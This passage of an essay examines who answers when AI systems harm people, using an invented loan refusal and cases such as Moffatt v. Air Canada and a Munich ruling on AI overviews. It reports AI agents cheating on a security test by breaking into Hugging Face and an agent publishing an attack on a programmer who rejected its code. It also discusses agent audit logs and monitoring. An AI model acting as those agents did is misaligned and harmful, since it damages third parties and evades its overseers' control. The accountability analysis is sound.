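In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because of tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves something wrong behind. One example is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. Many doctors faced such choices early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when ventilators were scarce. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not tragic, by delegating it, or by making it and bearing the psychological consequences. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine can be less of a psychological and moral burden than the alternatives, but only if people accept some gaps in responsibility. He claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and warns that some systems would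 make the burden heavier.

A hospital could relieve the doctor of the decision and still answer to the patient's family. It could let a system allocate ventilators, then explain the rule the system used, check that the system had applied it correctly, and compensate the family if the system had confused two patients' records. Someone at the hospital would still have to approve the rule, so part of the burden would remain, though not at the bedside. Danaher's argument is therefore a reason against holding a named person responsible for each tragic decision, but a much weaker reason against holding an institution responsible for the system. It has little bearing on the baker's case, because she lost her loan through an ordinary mistake.

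### Electronic persons

Premise 3 rules out the AI system as the responsible party, but lawmakers could try to make it one. In May 2016 the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs proposed, in a draft report on civil law rules for robots, that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might have the status of "electronic persons", with specific rights and obligations, including making good any damage they caused. In February 2017 the full Parliament asked the European Commission to consider the idea as a long-term option, together with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission did not take up electronic personhood, and in 2020 Parliament stated in a resolution that AI systems have no legal personality.

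The proposal had a precedent, because the law already treats companies as persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued. But a company can answer for harm because it has assets and humans run it. An electronic person would have neither assets nor people in charge unless somebody supplied them. If the lending agent were a legal person with an empty bank account, the baker might win her case against it and collect nothing.

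Companies have caused this problem too. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, a taxi injured a pedestrian. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies with the same owner, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court found the pedestrian's complaint insufficient to make the owner personally liable. A bank could use electronic persons in the same way, by making each of its agents legally separate and keeping the money for itself.

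Compulsory insurance would cover payment without anyone having to declare the robot a person, but the other requirements of premise 2 would remain. A capable agent may be able to write an account of its decision, and even a correction to its own instructions, but the people who control it decide whether the correction takes effect. There is also no obvious way to punish it. Champagne compares autonomous robots to sociopaths, since a machine that feels no pain has no reason to care about blame. A company feels no pain either, but a fine costs its owners money and a court can sometimes punish its managers. If AI systems one day owned property and had an interest in keeping it, premise 3 would need to be reconsidered.

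### Whether courts already find someone

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no need to name anyone in advance, because courts may be able to find a responsible party after harm occurs. Recent cases give this view some support.

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow customers to apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets, and Air Canada refused to reduce the fares.

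In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, including the chatbot's. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had provided no information about the chatbot, and the tribunal did not need to establish who had built it.

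A German case began with a mistake much like the one that made the baker lose her loan. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a publishing house's name and the German word for a scam. Above the usual links, Google displayed an AI overview, a summary its AI system writes from web material. The summary began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The system had connected the publisher with unrelated companies. In May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted the publisher and its subsidiary an injunction prohibiting Google from repeating most of the claims.

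German courts had previously treated search engines as indirect contributors to harm, with a duty to act only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* sets out the court's reasons for treating the overview differently:

- It summarised the search results in its own words and with its own structure.
- It contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
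- If Google had to remove only obvious violations, people could be left without a remedy for other false statements. They could not sue the linked websites, which had never made those statements.

The court concluded that Google had to answer for the overview because it alone had influence over the AI and its algorithms. The publishers did not have to prove that Google was at fault. The last of the court's reasons was partly that Google owed the victims a remedy because they needed one, which is close to the reasoning of premises 1 and 2. The sanctions can also reach humans, since the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order or have members of Google's management detained.

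German law on this point is unsettled. Google announced an appeal, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI search summaries. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the Berlin judges saw the operator as providing only a technical framework and thought users would understand that the summaries came from other websites. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider the question in an appeal from a court in Hamm.

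In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno concludes from the Munich judgment that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces. The court's reasoning does not clearly extend that far. Google built the model, turned it into a product and offered it to the public, so the court did not have to choose between a developer, an integrator and a deployer. The bank in the loan case, by contrast, bought its agent from another firm and does not have sole influence over it.

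In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as a company answers for the writers it employs. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing people with AI. If courts consistently applied such a rule, the bank would know before it bought a lending agent that it would have to answer for the agent's mistakes. The law would settle who is responsible in advance, without anyone having to name a responsible party for each system, and premise 4 would lose much of its force for deployers that are easy to find.

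California has passed a narrower law. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology develops. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* goes further and describes accountability as shifting to those who built, modified or deployed the system.

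AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own, but it does not assign responsibility to anyone. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the bakery were in California, the bank could not use the barred defense, but it could still argue that it had no way to foresee the mix-up and that the integrator was at fault. The integrator could try the same arguments against the developer. Defendants could therefore still use Matthias's point that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do as evidence about foreseeability.

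These legal developments also do little for people who don't know they have a complaint. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the publishers could read the overview by searching for their own names. The baker has only a refusal letter, and she may not know that an AI system assessed her application, let alone that it used another firm's default. Even the successful claimants had to persist. Moffatt was awarded C$650.88 in damages almost fifteen months after first applying for the reduced fare. When the publishers' lawyer emailed Google, the company replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form.

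Premise 4's claim that affected people *often* find nobody responsible is plausible but unmeasured. Court decisions cannot show how often this happens, because they concern people who found someone to sue and leave out those who gave up or never noticed the harm. The cases do suggest that the claim is weakest when a large company offers an AI system to the public under its own name, since a court can then identify the company fairly easily. Settling responsibility in advance helps more when several firms share the work or the affected person never sees the system.

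### A trivial system and an anonymous user

The claim covers every AI system that affects people, which may be a great many systems. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* gives AB 316's definition of AI as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. A phone keyboard that suggests the next word probably qualifies. But a poor suggestion is not a consequential decision, so premise 1 does not entitle anyone to an answer about it.

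Identifying a responsible party for the keyboard would still cost almost nothing, since a company already publishes it under its own name. Full traceability would be much more expensive and possibly harmful, because the company would have to store what people typed to explain each suggestion. Most users would rather put up with the bad suggestions. It therefore makes sense to require an identifiable responsible party for every system, and to make the duties to keep records and provide remedies depend on the stakes.

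Requiring an identifiable responsible party for every AI system also helps when people misjudge the stakes. A spam filter may seem trivial, but it can hide a bank's email asking a baker for a missing document, causing her application to lapse. If she can see which company provides the filter, she at least knows whom to ask.

The person responsible for harm can be harder to identify when the AI model is open-weight. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it on their own computer. Suppose an anonymous person uses one to write hundreds of false reviews accusing the bakery of giving customers food poisoning. That person is to blame, because they intended the harm and caused it, but the baker cannot find out who they are.

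She can easily find the developer, which may also be able to pay. But the developer has no record of what the model wrote on someone else's computer, and it cannot correct or switch off a copy it does not control. It therefore fails most of the conditions in premise 2. The Munich court's reason for holding Google responsible would not apply either, since the developer does not have sole influence over the modified model. Under AB 316, the developer could not blame the model's autonomy, but it could argue that the anonymous user was at fault.

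A law could require this user to register as the responsible party before running the model, but someone who wanted to defame a bakery would ignore it. The requirement can still apply to decisions by identifiable parties. The developer chose to publish the model, and a regulator could require it to explain before publication what misuse it had tested for. The review site chose to accept posts from unverified accounts, and it can remove the false reviews and change that policy. Each can answer for its own decision, but neither can answer in place of the person who ordered the reviews.

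## Choosing the responsible party without creating a scapegoat

The developer, the integrator and the bank can each answer for their own part in the refusal, but the baker needs one of them to handle her complaint until it is resolved. A bad choice could leave her with a company that can't repair the agent, or leave the loan officer taking the blame for a mistake he had little chance of catching.

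### Five tests applied to the loan

Proposals for allocating responsibility usually appeal to one or more of five tests, which point to different parties in the loan case:

| Test | Whom it picks | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the system | The bank and the integrator | The bank can suspend the agent and sets the officers' workload. The integrator can change how the agent matches records. |
| Knowledge of the risk | The developer, and perhaps the integrator | Testing may have shown the developer that its model merges similar names. |
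| Cheapest prevention | The integrator | It can add one check that protects every bank using the agent. |
| Ability to pay | The bank or the developer | Both probably have much more money than the integrator, and all three have more than the officer. |
| Profit from the use | All three companies | The bank saves staff time, and the other two earn fees. |

Assigning responsibility by control best fits ordinary ideas of fairness, since people reasonably object to answering for things they could not influence. But one party rarely has all the control. Even the loan officer has some nominal control, because he can decline to approve a memo.

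A test based on knowledge has to cover both what a party knew and what it could have found out with reasonable effort. Otherwise, a developer that never tried its model on similar names would escape responsibility that a more careful competitor would bear.

The prevention test comes from the economic analysis of law, in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Suppose the integrator could build the registration check for $30,000, or $1,500 for each of the twenty banks that use its agent. If loan officers did the same check by hand at five minutes per file, each would spend five hours a day checking sixty files. Retraining the model might cost the developer millions and still leave some names mixed up. On these invented figures, the integrator can prevent the harm most cheaply. But its check would be useless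 unless the bank's application form asked for a registration number, so both the integrator and the bank would have to act.

Ability to pay matters to the baker, but on its own it would make the richest company responsible for everyone else's mistakes. Insurance can also provide the money. Under the profit test, a party that gains from a risk should bear its costs. This is a good reason to consider the companies before the officer, who earns the same salary whether or not the agent saves the bank money. It does not help to choose among the companies.

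These conflicts are easier to handle if the parties can have different duties. The bank can answer to the baker, while the integrator does most of the work to prevent harm. In its contract with the integrator, the bank can require reimbursement for what the missing check has cost.

### Developers or deployers

Policy debates often reduce the chain to developers and deployers, and focus on which group should carry most of the duties. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, collected public comments on this question, and its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) found good arguments on both sides.

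The case for holding developers responsible is that they make critical decisions about a model before anyone else touches it. They also know things about it that nobody else does, so they may be best placed to document it and manage some of its risks. Those who favour duties for deployers reply that a system's effects depend on where and how an organisation uses it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on the operators who deploy algorithms, because it thought operators make the decisions that matter most to society. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that audits before deployment may miss how a model behaves in a particular setting.

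Both arguments apply to the bakery's case. The developer was best placed to discover that its model merged names. The bank knew what it was using the agent for and what a refused loan can do to a small business, but it could not inspect the model.

NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable according to their roles. Developers should tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers should report back on how they have changed it and what effects it has had. This is sensible, but the two sides disagree about the detailed division of responsibility, which NTIA left to be worked out elsewhere.

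In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Brown (2023) explains why no single division of responsibility will suit every case. Brown distinguishes systems that an organisation builds in-house, systems that depend on another company's model through a software connection called an API, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for a customer. An organisation that builds its own system can usually repair it. A small business that sells a service based on someone else's model may deal directly with the public but lack the power, access or skill to address every risk. If the integrator in the loan case is a ten-person firm renting a model from a large technology company, it can add the registration check but cannot retrain the model.

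Brown therefore wants regulators to require companies to share information along the supply chain, with a way for those near the customer to send problems back to the supplier best able to fix them. The paper is a rapid review, so it does not test whether such arrangements work. Bargaining power will probably affect them. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and liability, notes that deployers often bear an unjust share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power. That may be true of a small shop using a famous company's model, but a large bank buying from a small integrator could push the burden onto the integrator.

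In the Lawfare article *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) favours developers as the starting point. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and they can spread the cost of safety across all their customers through the price. The argument is stronger for opaque systems, because outsiders can hardly detect or repair the defects. Herbosch uses "developer" to mean the producer of an AI agent or system. That description fits the integrator in the loan case at least as well as the company that trained the underlying model.

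Herbosch makes an exception for users who understand the risks. A doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should answer for that choice. Otherwise developers might withhold imperfect tools that are useful to competent users. He argues that users' accountability should grow with their ability to make informed decisions about deployment. If the integrator told the bank that the agent mismatched 2% of files, and the bank still gave its officers sixty files a day, much of the responsibility would move to the bank.

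This exception could encourage developers to issue long warnings and blame the customer for every later mistake. Herbosch partly anticipates this problem. He accepts that the risks of a complex system may be hard to convey, and thinks developers should face stronger accountability when they cannot adequately inform users. A warning should therefore shift responsibility only if the recipient could understand it and act on it. The bank would not have known to look out for firms with similar names if it had been warned only that "the agent may make errors."

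Others would divide responsibility by how the human and the system worked together. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes using an agent purely as a tool, planning with it, and cases in which the agent drifts away on its own. Ordinary law on defective products and warnings would still govern the pure tool cases. According to *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

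### The moral crumple zone

Companies can also satisfy a demand for a responsible party by naming an employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. As EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers working in industry, summarises her idea, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology.

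One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016), an account by the concept's authors, calls it the clearest example. The accident developed in a few minutes:

1. The plane flew into a storm, and ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed.
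2. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand.
3. One of the pilots raised the nose, and the plane climbed, lost speed and stalled.
4. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept. When the pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again, which made the correct action seem wrong.
5. The crew never recovered from the stall.

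The pilots made serious errors, which is compatible with Elish's argument. But the airline had not trained them to fly by hand at high altitude when the speed readings failed, and they had little practice because the autopilot normally did that work. The automation then returned control to them at an exceptionally difficult moment. An explanation limited to "pilot error" leaves out the people who designed the instruments, warnings and training.

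The Slate account describes a moral crumple zone as more than scapegoating, which usually requires an accuser who wants to deflect blame. A moral crumple zone can appear without any such intention, because the system's design keeps a human formally in charge after most of the control has moved elsewhere.

MIT Technology Review reported that Elish has compared the crash with one in 2018, when a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had reportedly been watching a video on her phone, so she bore some responsibility. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and it relied on one person to stay alert for hours when she usually had nothing to do.

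The loan officer is in a similar position because his approval is on the file, but he had little chance to check the basis for the memo. Case studies such as Elish's explain how a person like him can be blamed. They cannot establish how often this happens, because they start from accidents that were already well known.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) provides some evidence from ordinary workplaces. The researchers interviewed 16 workers based in the United States: six doctors, five bank employees and five people who either held management jobs or worked where software allocated tasks. All had used a decision-support system for at least three months. The interviews lasted about an hour and a half, and the workers demonstrated how they used the systems. The researchers then compared who made the consequential decision, who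 could challenge it and who had to explain it.

They found three roles for AI. In healthcare it was an *assistant* that gave doctors suggestions, while the doctors made the final decision and answered for it. The doctors mainly wanted help checking the output, such as a warning that a scan's quality might have reduced the system's accuracy.

In finance the AI was an *arbiter*. Automated underwriting systems approved or denied loans, and bank staff had to explain the results to customers. Lee and colleagues call such workers "explainers-of-record". One banker said that customers never ask the system why it turned them down, because "they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other denied. He could only tell the customer that he was sorry and didn't know why. Two branch managers remembered customers who had gone bankrupt after medical-insurance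 problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it.

The AI acted as a *manager* when its output became the default. Two crew members at a chain said someone came in to check whether staff were following the scheduling system. A recruiting director could depart from an AI recommendation but said doing so "feels like the decision that needs defending."

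Lee and colleagues call the common problem *accountability-authority asymmetry*. Workers remain accountable for an outcome after some or all of the authority over it has moved to the AI system. The asymmetry was clearest among the finance workers. In the bakery's case, the agent is closer to the loan officer's manager than his assistant if rejecting a memo means falling behind on his sixty files and justifying himself to a supervisor. A job description alone would not reveal this, and the agent might appear to be his assistant because the bank's policy lets him reject memos.

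Each AI role in the study came mostly from one sector, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the role from those of working in a hospital or a bank. They did not interview the executives who bought the systems, the engineers who designed them or the customers. A sample of sixteen people is also too small to show how common the asymmetry is. The study included software that follows fixed rules, so some of the systems may have been fairly simple.

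The finance workers described having to explain decisions, often to disappointed customers, but the study does not report that their employers punished them or that courts held them liable. It shows only that some of the conditions for Elish's moral crumple zone exist in ordinary work. Whether workers also get the blame probably depends on what happens when a customer suffers serious harm and somebody looks for a culprit.

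### A name for every decision

In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed. Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe wrote the accompanying article, which SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) quotes at length.

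The panel's main worry was that companies would use an agent's supposed autonomy to avoid blame. Panellist Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore pointed out that a system engineers call autonomous need not be autonomous morally or legally. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University disagreed with the statement and argued that governance need not fail if agents are treated as autonomous. These are expert opinions, and the vote does not measure what has worked in practice.

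Two of the article's recommendations are hard to follow together. The first is "Name a human accountable for every decision", because regulators, courts and boards will want someone to hold responsible. The second is "Govern the system, not the agent", which spreads responsibility among the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it would do. A bank could comply with the first in an afternoon by putting the loan officer's name on every memo, but the second would require it to renegotiate contracts, test the agent and review workloads. If the bank did only the first, the loan officer would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

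The recommendations fit together better if the named person answers for how the system is managed and the company answers for the harm the system causes. The head of lending could have the forward-looking duty of overseeing the agent without having to defend each refusal as though she had made it herself. This gives up the literal demand for a human who is accountable for every decision, but that demand is unrealistic when an agent handles thousands of applications, unless the human is allowed to approve most of them without reading them.

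Anyone named as the responsible party needs the means to carry out her duties. She must explain decisions, so she needs *information*, including the records behind a score. She must correct decisions, so she needs the *authority* to override the agent, suspend it and demand repairs. To do this well and compensate people for harm, she needs *resources*: time, staff and access to money. If any of these is missing, she will be accountable for something she cannot do. The underwriting staff lacked information when they could not explain a denial, and they lacked authority when they could not add a customer's medical history. The officer with sixty files a day lacks time, even if he has information and authority.

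Authority, information and resources must therefore match accountability. This condition should protect employees more than companies. An officer can truthfully say that he had no access to the source records and no power to slow the work down. A bank that says the same has usually chosen that position, since it could have negotiated for access, bought another product or kept human underwriters. If companies could use the condition as an excuse, the least informed and worst funded would have the least to answer for. A company should instead have to meet the condition before it puts the system into use.

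Some regulators have proposed parts of this. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), Malaysia's proposed right to human review would require a reviewer with the authority and competence to overrule the system. That would help the baker if the reviewer also had enough time. Singapore's financial regulator has proposed guidelines that would make boards and senior management answer for decisions in lending, risk and fraud. Unlike a loan officer, senior managers can change budgets and workloads.

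### The company behind a self-driving car

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles who answers for a self-driving car before the car may drive itself on the road. The government must authorise the vehicle, and can do so only if it is satisfied that the car can drive itself safely and legally without a human watching the road. The Act also requires the government to set safety principles under which such cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

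Each authorisation names an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or the company that developed the software. This company must show that it is of good repute, has good financial standing and can meet its obligations. It then has general responsibility for making sure that the car continues to meet the standard. The company has much of what a responsible party needs: the money to pay, the technical ability to correct the system and a duty to share information with the authorities.

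The *user-in-charge* is the person who could take over the driving. While the car is driving itself, that person is not criminally responsible for how it drives, so the police cannot prosecute them if it runs a red light. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The protection ends if the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. The car must give enough warning to make taking over realistic, which the autopilot on Flight 447 did not give its pilots.

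Interface describes the manufacturer or software developer as directly liable for offences that result from how the car drives. The Act is mainly regulatory. Officials can fine the authorised company, order it to provide redress, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false safety information can be a crime. The company must also nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it provides, and prosecutors can charge that person if the company commits such an offence. The individual therefore answers for a defined task within their control.

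Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays for harm the car causes while driving itself and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian does not have to work out which company was at fault and can receive compensation while the companies are still arguing about the cause. The party that pays the victim therefore does not have to be the one that could have prevented the accident.

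Interface proposes extending the same logic to AI agents through a scheme with five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, users supervise closely and keep most of the liability. Liability begins to shift to developers and integrators at levels 3 and 4, and at level 5 they bear the larger share because the user has little control.

The analogy works well for the loan officer, who resembles the user-in-charge, but less well for the bank. A passenger cannot decide how much attention a self-driving car needs, whereas the bank chose a workload that made its officers' supervision almost meaningless. If greater autonomy automatically moved liability to the developer, a bank could reduce its own responsibility by supervising less. The scheme would have to account for who chose the level of autonomy.

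Cars are also easier to regulate than most agents. Driving is a familiar task with an established standard of care, and cars already have number plates and compulsory insurance. Lending, hiring and coding agents have much less in common. There is also little evidence yet about how the Act works in practice, since in 2025 the government was planning to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027.

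### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Systems without an obvious owner are harder to fit into such a scheme. Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have proposed sorting AI agents much as medieval English law sorted animals. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that the law treated most domestic dogs as safe and regulated dangerous ones through their owners. People tolerated foxes and tried to eliminate wolves.

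The proposal measures an agent's *dangerousness* and *domesticity*. Dangerousness is the harm the agent could do, which increases if, for example, it has access to money. Domesticity is how far someone can control the agent and answer for it. The examples below come from Farrar and from an interview with Weinstock in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
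|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients |
| No clear owner | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The framework gives regulators a reason to treat some agents differently from others. A bank's website might block any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner, while a shop might let unidentified agents browse but not buy. The framework is less useful for choosing among several possible owners. In its terms, the lending agent is probably a pit bull, since it affects people's livelihoods and has identifiable companies behind it, but the framework does not determine whether the bank, the integrator or the developer is the responsible owner.

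It also risks confusing an agent that has no owner with one whose owner is hidden. The fox example closely resembles the experience of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib. After he rejected a contribution from an AI agent, the agent published an article attacking him. Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026) reports that the person responsible for the agent later contacted him anonymously. Someone was responsible, and Shambaugh needed a way to identify them.

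The same disagreement has arisen over a much larger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Farrar presents this as one version of the wolf scenario. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to a similar reading by a United Nations scientific panel. They think that treating the break-in mainly as a loss of control over AI sidelines established rules of corporate liability. They have the better argument about who should answer, because everyone knew which company had built the agents and was running the test, even if the agents may have surprised their makers.

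Weinstock's harder case is a future in which thousands of agents delegate work to one another until nobody can connect a harm to the person who set the first task. He suggests that AI systems may eventually need some legal status, perhaps modeled on incorporation, so that they can sue and be sued. A paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), gives a historical reason for doubt. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but the law has always dealt with them through human officeholders who could be found, questioned and replaced, and incorporating an agent would not supply one.

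Weinstock also describes "set it and forget it" agents, which keep running after their original task has ended, and compares them to stray dogs. Such an agent may be impossible to trace by the time it harms someone, but usually a person started it and did not arrange for it to stop. A rule requiring an owner and an end date before an agent could run would apply while that person was still easy to find.

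## Traceability: following a decision back to a party

An owner's name on a register is of little use unless somebody can connect a particular decision to the agent that made it, and the agent to the people behind it. In the baker's case, this requires finding out what the agent did with her application, who authorised it to do that, and whose contribution made a difference to the refusal. Each question needs its own evidence. The bank could have a complete log of the agent's actions but no record of who gave it access to the credit database. Even with both, it might not know whether a less hurried loan officer would have prevented the refusal.

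### What the agent did

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe five properties that a system needs before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict on something it did.

| Dimension | The auditor's question | What the bank's log would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Which credit file the agent opened, what it searched for and what it found |
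| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Retries, blocked attempts and approvals, such as a second search with a looser spelling |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | The details that each rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was behind it? | Links from the search back to the person who put the agent to work |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Protection against changes after the baker complained |

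A log can record every relevant action and still omit the details needed to reconstruct them. The entry "credit database queried" shows that a search took place, but nobody can reconstruct the search without its terms and results. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many of the relevant actions a log records and how much of the necessary detail it keeps for each.

Missing log fields do the most damage when an auditor checks whether an agent followed the rules. Suppose the bank's policy is that the agent may count a default against an applicant only if the registration numbers match. An auditor needs both numbers to check this. If the integrator designed the log without a field for the number in the credit file, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy, however many entries the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that when a rule depends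 on a field missing from every relevant entry, the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate". They concede that this is not a deep result, but it means that whoever designs the log decides, long before any complaint, which questions an auditor will be able to answer. The proof covers only rules that a machine can check. A rule such as "treat small businesses fairly" would still need human judgement.

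Integrity comes in four levels:

- *Level 0:* anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- *Level 1:* nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries themselves have no cryptographic protection.
- *Level 2:* each entry contains a hash of the one before it, a short code computed from its contents. Changing an entry breaks the links that follow.
- *Level 3:* entries also carry digital signatures, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the bank's own system.

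If the bank signs its log only after the baker complains, the signature doesn't show whether the entries were changed before then. A bank that holds the signing key could also sign an altered copy without detection, unless an outside party already has the original or its hash.

For responsibility, the main measure is *attribution completeness*:

attribution completeness = relevant actions whose whole chain an auditor can recover ÷ all relevant actions

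The chain runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who set the work going. Suppose the lending agent hands credit searches to a sub-agent that specialises in matching company records, and that the bank's head of lending authorised the whole process. An invented log of the baker's application might look like this:

| Action | Actual chain | What the log identifies | Parties recovered |
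|---|---|---|---|
| Read the accounts | Document reader → lending agent → head of lending | All of them | 3 of 3 |
| Search the credit database | Search tool → matching agent → lending agent → head of lending | Search tool and matching agent | 2 of 4 |
| Score the application | Scoring tool → lending agent → head of lending | All of them | 3 of 3 |
| Draft the memo | Lending agent → head of lending | Both | 2 of 2 |
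| Approve the memo | Loan officer → head of lending | "Approved", with no name | 0 of 2 |

Three of the five chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. The measure counts every action equally, even though the two incomplete chains belong to the search that introduced the false default and the approval that let it through. If the bank also logged complete chains for a hundred routine actions, its score would rise to 103 ÷ 105, or about 0.98, without helping the baker.

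It is less clear how far real systems fall short. Nian and colleagues support their case with three studies, all using tools they had built themselves. In one, they ran a security scanner on six well-known open-source agent projects. It produced 617 findings, of which it rated 269 critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model. These findings identify security weaknesses but don't measure auditability. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such weaknesses is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible but indirect evidence. The scanner's raw counts also need caution, because when a later version examined another platform, OpenClaw, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

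More direct evidence on feasibility comes from Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a human, and writes a signed and hash-chained entry. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Slowness is therefore a weak excuse for not keeping records, though the delay figure leaves out the resources needed to store and review them. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It identified the immediate executor of each action but not the whole chain behind it, so the bank could install it and still have the gap at the credit search.

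In the remaining study, researchers examined what an auditor can do when the logs are gone. They hid a statistical signal in each agent's wording that someone with the right key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, this method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the correct agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identifier, it still attributed 21% to 25% correctly, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. An auditor might learn this way that the matching agent wrote the sentence about the default. However, the signal could not show which file the agent had opened, and it would have to be in place beforehand.

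None of these records would explain the agent's reasoning. Nian and colleagues limit the audit to actions that bear on a rule, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and handoffs, and leave out the model's internal states. A good log could show that the matching agent opened the other firm's file and that the default in that file ended up in the memo, but not why the model treated two names as one. The baker can prove the mistake without knowing why it happened, though the developer may need to know in order to repair the model. The log could also preserve the agent's written account of its own reasons, but only as evidence of what the agent wrote.

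### Who authorised it

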